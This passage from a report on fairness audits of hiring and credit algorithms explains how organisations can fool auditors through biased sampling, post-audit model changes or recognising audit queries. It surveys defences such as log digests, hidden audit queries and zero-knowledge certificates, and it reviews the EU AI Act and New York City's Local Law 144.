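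Verma and colleagues calculate how much damage a company can do by switching models after an audit. If the auditor examined k people and the new model has to give the same answers for them, the company can still increase the gap in acceptance rates by at least

(N − k) / s

where s is the size of the larger group. N is the number of people whose decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap: rejected people in the favoured group and accepted people in the other. In the 1,000-applicant example, N is 200 + 175 = 375 and s is 500. An auditor who examined 100 people could not stop the company from raising the gap from 0.25 to 0.80. To rule out any increase, the auditor would have to examine all 375.

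This result assumes that the company's model can give any answer for each person, and that the auditor never sees decisions made after the audit. In experiments with logistic regression and neural networks, the gap grew by less than the formula allows, because those models were not flexible enough to change every answer separately.

| Result | What the auditor lacks | What could expose the manipulation |
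|---|---|---|
| *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* | Independent records of decisions | Comparing acceptance rates with the organisation's full records |
| Lafargue and colleagues | A large enough sample for the chosen tests | More records or a more sensitive test |
| Verma and colleagues | Decisions made after the audit | Checking later decisions |
| Celis and colleagues | Any trusted information about the true population | Trusted records that link groups to features or decisions |

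### Genuine records with unfair labels

A complete, unaltered file can still hide discrimination, because its outcome labels may record earlier unfair judgements. Suppose Y is a manager's rating, the manager rated 83 qualified people in B as unqualified, and the system then rejected all of them. B's true positive rate in the file is 0.898, the same as when a curator relabelled those 83 people to deceive an auditor.

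This time, the auditor's checks find nothing wrong. The file passes a representativeness test because the reference data contain the same ratings, and matching confirms that each rating is the one the manager gave. The disparate-impact ratio is still 0.583, so the auditor can see that the system accepts fewer people from B, but cannot tell from the file whether B had fewer qualified applicants or the manager was prejudiced.

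Labels based on later events, such as loan repayment, are harder to bias in this way, but they don't exist for the people a lender rejected.

Suppose the auditor has accurate records of every decision and every repayment. The system accepted 175 people from B, of whom 150 repaid. Any number of the 325 people it rejected might have repaid if accepted, so B's true positive rate could be anything from 150/475 = 0.32 to 1. For A, it could be anything from 225/425 = 0.53 to 1. The true rates are 0.60 for B and 0.90 for A, but the records are equally consistent with a system that accepts qualified people from both groups at the same rate, or with one that favours B.

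## Designing an audit that depends less on the curator's data

An auditor can avoid some of these limits by collecting evidence directly instead of testing a file the curator has prepared. How far this is possible depends on the auditor's access. A regulator may be able to take records from the organisation's own systems, while an outside researcher may only be able to send test cases to the live system and read the answers.

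### Drawing the sample from the full records

An auditor with enough legal power can draw a random sample from the complete decision log as it stood before the audit was announced. To make later changes to the log detectable, the organisation could, for example, send the regulator a digest of it every month. A digest is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if even one record does. The regulator can store the digest without seeing anyone's data. When an audit begins, the organisation hands over the log, and the auditor recomputes the digest, checks that it matches the stored one and draws the sample.

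This prevents the curator from choosing which 826 of the 1,000 records to disclose, from redrawing samples until one passes, and from editing records after sending the digest. It does not prevent false entries made at the time of the decision, like the Connecticut troopers' entries, so the auditor still has to match some records against an outside source. The main difficulties are obtaining the legal power and keeping a large amount of personal data secure.

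Before drawing the sample, the auditor should choose the measures and a minimum size for each group. At the acceptance rates in the 1,000-applicant example, sampling about 200 people from each group gives an 80% chance that the 95% interval for the disparate-impact ratio excludes 0.8. If the true ratio were 0.75, the auditor would need about 4,300 from each group for the same chance. When group B makes up only 10% of applicants, a simple random sample needs about 2,000 people to include 200 from B, so sampling each group separately requires fewer people.

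Testing for equality of opportunity requires larger samples because the measure includes only qualified people. To measure the gap in true positive rates to within 0.05, the auditor needs about 500 qualified people from each group, which means sampling about 1,000 people from each if half are qualified.

Even a perfect log does not show whether the people a lender rejected would have repaid. A regulator could find out by having the lender approve some of them at random. If the lender approved 100 of the 325 rejected applicants from B, about 31 would repay. The auditor could then place B's true positive rate between about 0.55 and 0.67, whereas the log alone only narrows it to between 0.32 and 1. But the other 69 or so would default, and someone would have to cover the losses.

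### Querying the live system

An auditor who cannot obtain the log can send test cases to the system. The auditor chooses the people in these cases and knows their groups, so the curator cannot alter anyone's record or leave anyone out. However, the auditor has to find realistic cases, and the result applies only to people who resemble the people in those cases.

The organisation may also recognise the audit and answer differently from usual. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite a case that Reuters reported in 2025. Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public ad library for scams. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names they used, ran the same searches and deleted the ads it found. The library then looked cleaner to the regulators, although Meta had not introduced systematic screening.

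An organisation that knows the audit set needs to change very few answers. Godinot and colleagues show that to bring the gap in acceptance rates from d down to a tolerance ε, it must change at least

(d − ε) × n_min

answers, where n_min is the number of people in the smaller group. With 400 queries split equally between two groups, hiding an excess gap of 0.01 takes two changes. Hiding an excess of 0.20 takes 40, but only eight if the smaller group has 40 people. An auditor should therefore balance the groups.

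To catch such changes, the auditor can include check queries, for which the auditor already knows the system's usual answer. If the organisation changes m of n answers and the auditor has k checks, the chance that at least one check exposes a change is

1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ

Here q is the probability that the organisation cannot tell a check from any other query. Suppose the organisation changes two of 400 answers and the auditor has 20 checks that the organisation cannot recognise, so q = 1. The chance of detection is then 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 10%. If the organisation had to change 40 answers, the chance would be 88%. Check queries are therefore good at detecting changes that hide large disparities but poor at detecting small adjustments near the threshold.

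The auditor can obtain the usual answer by submitting the same case earlier through the ordinary public service. Godinot and colleagues also suggest having crowd workers supply the answers, but this is riskier because even an honest system can make mistakes and so give different answers from the crowd workers.

### Hiding the audit queries in a larger set

Adding more checks is expensive, so Godinot and colleagues propose making the organisation change more answers. Their protocol hides the audit set inside a larger candidate set:

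1. The auditor and the organisation agree on a long list of cases.
2. The organisation runs its model on the whole list, stores the answers in a table and sends the auditor a digest of the table. It can no longer change an answer without the auditor noticing.
3. The auditor picks the audit set at random from the list and retrieves only those answers, using a method called private information retrieval.

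In simplified form, the auditor sends an encrypted row of numbers, with a 1 at the position of the answer it wants and a 0 everywhere else. The organisation multiplies this row by its table without decrypting the row. Everything except the wanted answer becomes zero, and only the auditor can decrypt the result. The organisation never learns which answers the auditor read, and the auditor learns no more about the model than in an ordinary audit.

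To pass reliably, the organisation now has to narrow the gap across the whole list. Godinot and colleagues prove that it can pass with probability at least 1 − δ by changing

(d − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)) × N_min

answers, where N_min is the size of the smaller group in the whole list. The square root is a safety margin against an unlucky draw. For 200 people per group and δ = 5%, the margin is 0.21, which is larger than many tolerances, so the formula is too cautious for small audits.

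A standard approximation gives a more realistic figure. Suppose the list has 2,000 cases, the auditor reads 400, the groups are equal in size, acceptance rates are near one half, the true gap between them is 0.11 and the tolerance is 0.10. For a 95% chance of passing, the organisation would have to change about 84 answers. The 20 checks would then have a 58% chance of catching at least one changed answer, up from 10%. However, with a sample of only 400, the system would pass by chance about 41% of the time even if the organisation changed nothing, and hiding the queries does not fix this.

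Godinot and colleagues also calculated detection rates for real datasets, assuming that the organisation wants to hide half of its gap, that the auditor has 50 checks and that q is 0.8:

| | Smaller group's share | Changes, known audit set | Changes, hidden audit set | Detection, known | Detection, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card default, by gender | 40% | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
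| COMPAS, by race | 34% | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
| Hate speech, by language | 8% | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

These figures probably overstate the benefit. In all three rows, the number of changes for the hidden set is enough to remove the gap completely rather than halve it, which alone doubles the share of answers that the organisation changes. For COMPAS, the same standard approximation suggests that about 94 changes would give the organisation an 80% chance of passing, the study's target, and the detection rate would be about 75% instead of 90%.

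The protocol itself is fast. Retrieving one answer took about 0.03 seconds from a table of 128 megabytes and 3.6 seconds from one of 8 gigabytes. The organisation also has to run its model on every case in the list. Because it knows the list, it can still use a fairer model for those cases than for real applicants. If the auditor sent encrypted cases that the model could process without decrypting them, no shared list would be needed, but Godinot and colleagues consider this too slow and restrictive for now.

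### Keeping the reference data private

An auditor can also collect cases with known outcomes and check whether the system's answers are plausible. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues study an auditor who treats answers as honest if their error rate on such a dataset is below a threshold. They prove that this check fails if the organisation knows the dataset and the threshold. The organisation can then work out which sets of answers the auditor would accept and pick one that is also fair. At least one set must be both plausible and fair, because otherwise the auditor could have concluded without an audit that the system was unfair.

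The 1,000-applicant example shows why keeping the outcome labels private matters. The system makes 225 mistakes, an error rate of 22.5%. To equalise the acceptance rates, the organisation can reject 62 more people from A and accept 63 more from B, so that each group has 238 acceptances. If the labels are public, it can reject unqualified people from A and accept qualified people from B. Every change then corrects a mistake, and the error rate falls to 10%. If the labels are private and the organisation chooses at random, most of the changes create new mistakes, and the error rate rises to about 28%. An auditor who flags error rates above 25% would therefore catch the manipulation only if the labels were private.

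A real organisation would do better than choosing at random if it changed the decisions its model was least sure about. The chance of detection also depends on the reference data. According to Garcia Bourrée and colleagues' theorem, it rises with the distance between the reference labels and the nearest fair set of answers, relative to the threshold, and is zero if the reference labels are perfectly fair. But the theorem's geometry assumes answers on a continuous scale, so it is only a rough guide to yes-or-no decisions. In the example, the error rate rises even though the two groups have equal shares of qualified people.

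In the experiments, models used census data from Minnesota to predict whether people had jobs, and CelebA photographs to predict attributes such as whether someone was smiling. The audits compared white people with everyone else in the census data, and men with women in the photographs. The simulated organisation altered the answers using four standard methods for repairing unfair models. It could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points, often the model's entire gap.

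The auditor set the threshold at the error rate of the most accurate model the researchers could train. As the number of queries rose from 100 to 5,000, the gap the organisation could hide fell to zero for the smiling attribute. For the other photo attribute and both employment models, the organisation could still hide a gap. A smile is easy to recognise, so models whose answers haven't been altered have similar error rates, and the threshold can be tight. Employment is harder to predict, and an auditor cannot easily distinguish altered answers from the unaltered answers of a mediocre model. A threshold this strict could also flag an honest organisation whose model is less accurate than the best one.

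Private reference data are expensive to collect and become less useful once an audit has used them, because the organisation has seen the queries and can try to find the correct answers before the next audit.

### Choosing queries adaptively and sharing them among auditors

Two studies from 2026 try to make querying more efficient. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) describes an auditor who chooses each query based on the previous answers. The auditor learns how the system's decisions differ between groups without reconstructing the whole model, which protects the organisation's trade secrets. The audit also shows where the disparity is largest, for example among applicants with low incomes.

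Their method also covers an organisation that alters some answers when the audit starts to look unfavourable, but only if the probability of alteration stays below one half. The guarantee therefore does not cover an organisation that can change any answer it likes. An auditor who queries adaptively also cannot use the hidden-query protocol unchanged, because Godinot and colleagues' guarantees assume an audit set drawn at random.

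Realistic cases can be hard to find, because patient records and job applications are sensitive and many hospitals and employers may each hold only a few. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues address this problem in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026), with a method built for large language models that classify text. Each auditor queries the model with its own cases and shares only four counts: the number of people in each group and the number of favourable decisions for each group. The auditors then add up the counts, which gives the same gap between the groups as one auditor would find with all the cases. Averaging the auditors' separate gaps can give a very different answer.

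However, nobody can check another auditor's counts, and some auditors may be working for the organisation. In a simulation with 20 honest auditors, the true gap was −0.23. Two dishonest auditors were enough to move the estimate into the range that counts as fair, and a third moved it past zero.

As a defence, the auditors work in rounds, with a fixed number of queries per round. Each auditor gives less weight to colleagues whose counts don't fit what those colleagues reported earlier. Honest auditors draw from the same set of cases every time, so their rates stay stable, while a dishonest auditor has to keep adjusting to cancel out everyone else's reports. In the experiments, no model with a moderate or large gap passed as fair, even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest. Audits of models close to the threshold were the hardest to protect. A dishonest auditor who reported the same false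 rates in every round would presumably be harder to spot, although the fixed number of queries limits the damage. The method assumes that dishonest auditors do not coordinate with each other and that the organisation cannot recognise audit queries.

### What a fairness certificate proves

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. To produce a fairness certificate, an organisation first publishes digests of its model and its data. It then computes a proof of a statement such as "the model with this digest, applied to the records with that digest, has a gap in acceptance rates below 0.05". Anyone can verify the proof without seeing the model or the records.

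Godinot and colleagues describe several versions. A protocol from 2023 proves that a developer trained a decision tree under a fairness constraint. One from 2024 supports audits without making the model or the data public, and one from 2025 checks fairness on the data a system receives while in use.

A certificate shows that the arithmetic is correct and that the model is the one in the digest, but not that the records are true. A curator with the 37-swap file could obtain a valid certificate that the disparate-impact ratio is 0.806, and the digest would prove only that the curator used that file. To prevent this, someone other than the curator would have to vouch for each record when it was created. For example, applicants could digitally sign their own answers about race and sex.

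These proofs also require the organisation's cooperation and can take a lot of computation. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the proofs had yet to be adopted. Auditors can instead use secure hardware, which runs the audit inside a protected chip, but they then have to trust the manufacturer.

### Changes to the system after the audit

An organisation can pass any of these audits honestly and then change the system. The bound from Verma and colleagues, described earlier, implies that a larger audit reduces how much the organisation can then widen the gap, but rules out any increase only once the auditor has examined every decision the organisation could reverse to widen it.

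They also show that the problem gets worse if the audit sample has to be representative. In the 1,000-applicant example, an auditor who examined 100 people could in theory choose them all from the 375 whose decisions the organisation would want to reverse. An increase of 0.55 would still be possible, but the acceptance rates in that sample would be very different from the true ones. If the auditor instead takes 50 people from each group and the sample must show a gap of at least 0.20, close to the true 0.25, at most 40 of them can come from the 375, and the possible increase rises to 0.67.

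The organisation can deposit a copy of the audited model so that the auditor can keep checking later decisions by rerunning the model on a random sample of them. If the organisation has changed 5% of its decisions, checking 59 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one that does not match the model's output. Organisations update their models for good reasons, so they would need to deposit each new version and have it audited too.

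### What EU law lets regulators demand

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, classifies many systems used in hiring and credit scoring as high-risk. As of December 2026, its main rules for these systems do not yet apply, because the European Union amended the Act in July to postpone them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

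If a system is already in use on the relevant date, the rules will apply to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank that introduces a credit model in November 2027 could therefore keep using it outside these rules, as long as it does not significantly change the model's design.

Once the rules apply, Article 10 will require training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Providers, the companies that develop the systems, will have to examine the data for bias. High-risk systems will also have to keep automatic logs. Articles 19 and 26 generally require these logs to be kept for at least six months, so an auditor who arrives a year after a decision may find that the log no longer exists. The Act does not require the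 logs to record anyone's protected group.

The technical standards meant to spell out these duties are also late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared and that the others were still in development.

The amended Act lets providers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias if no other data would do. But they may not pass these data to other parties, and they must delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. These conditions protect the people whose data are used, but they also seem to leave an outside auditor dependent on the provider's own calculations. The original data may be gone by the time a regulator wants to check those calculations.

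Public authorities have the strongest rights of access. Under Article 74, the national market surveillance authorities that enforce the Act can obtain the training, validation and test data of high-risk systems. Bodies that enforce equality law can request documents through these authorities, which must ask the provider for them if necessary. An independent auditor has no comparable right, and most providers of hiring and credit systems will be able to assess their own compliance without an outside body.

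The EU's AI Office has wider powers over a smaller set of systems, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those that form part of very large online platforms. Its powers do not cover systems that banks provide under financial supervision. The AI Office can order access to a system, require the company to retain data, inspect its premises, copy its records and appoint outside auditors. It can also fine a company for supplying incorrect or misleading information. It could therefore draw its own sample from records that the company had to preserve.

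### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, which requires the yearly bias audits of hiring tools described earlier, already applies, but it gives auditors much less. The employer commissions the audit, and the auditor has no legal power to demand records that the employer or the tool's vendor withholds. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that the audits measure only disparate impact, and only by race and gender.

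In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement of New York City's Local Law 144 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's enforcement agency had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the Comptroller also criticised the agency for handling complaints inconsistently, rarely looking for violations on its own initiative and reviewing bias audits inadequately. The agency agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

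Langley (2026) reports in *NYC Local Law 144* that the law's penalties start at $500 for a first violation. That amount is unlikely to deter a large employer, so an auditor working under the law has to obtain access by contract. Before accepting the job, the auditor can insist on drawing the sample from the full applicant log, contacting some of the applicants and stating in the published summary who selected the records.
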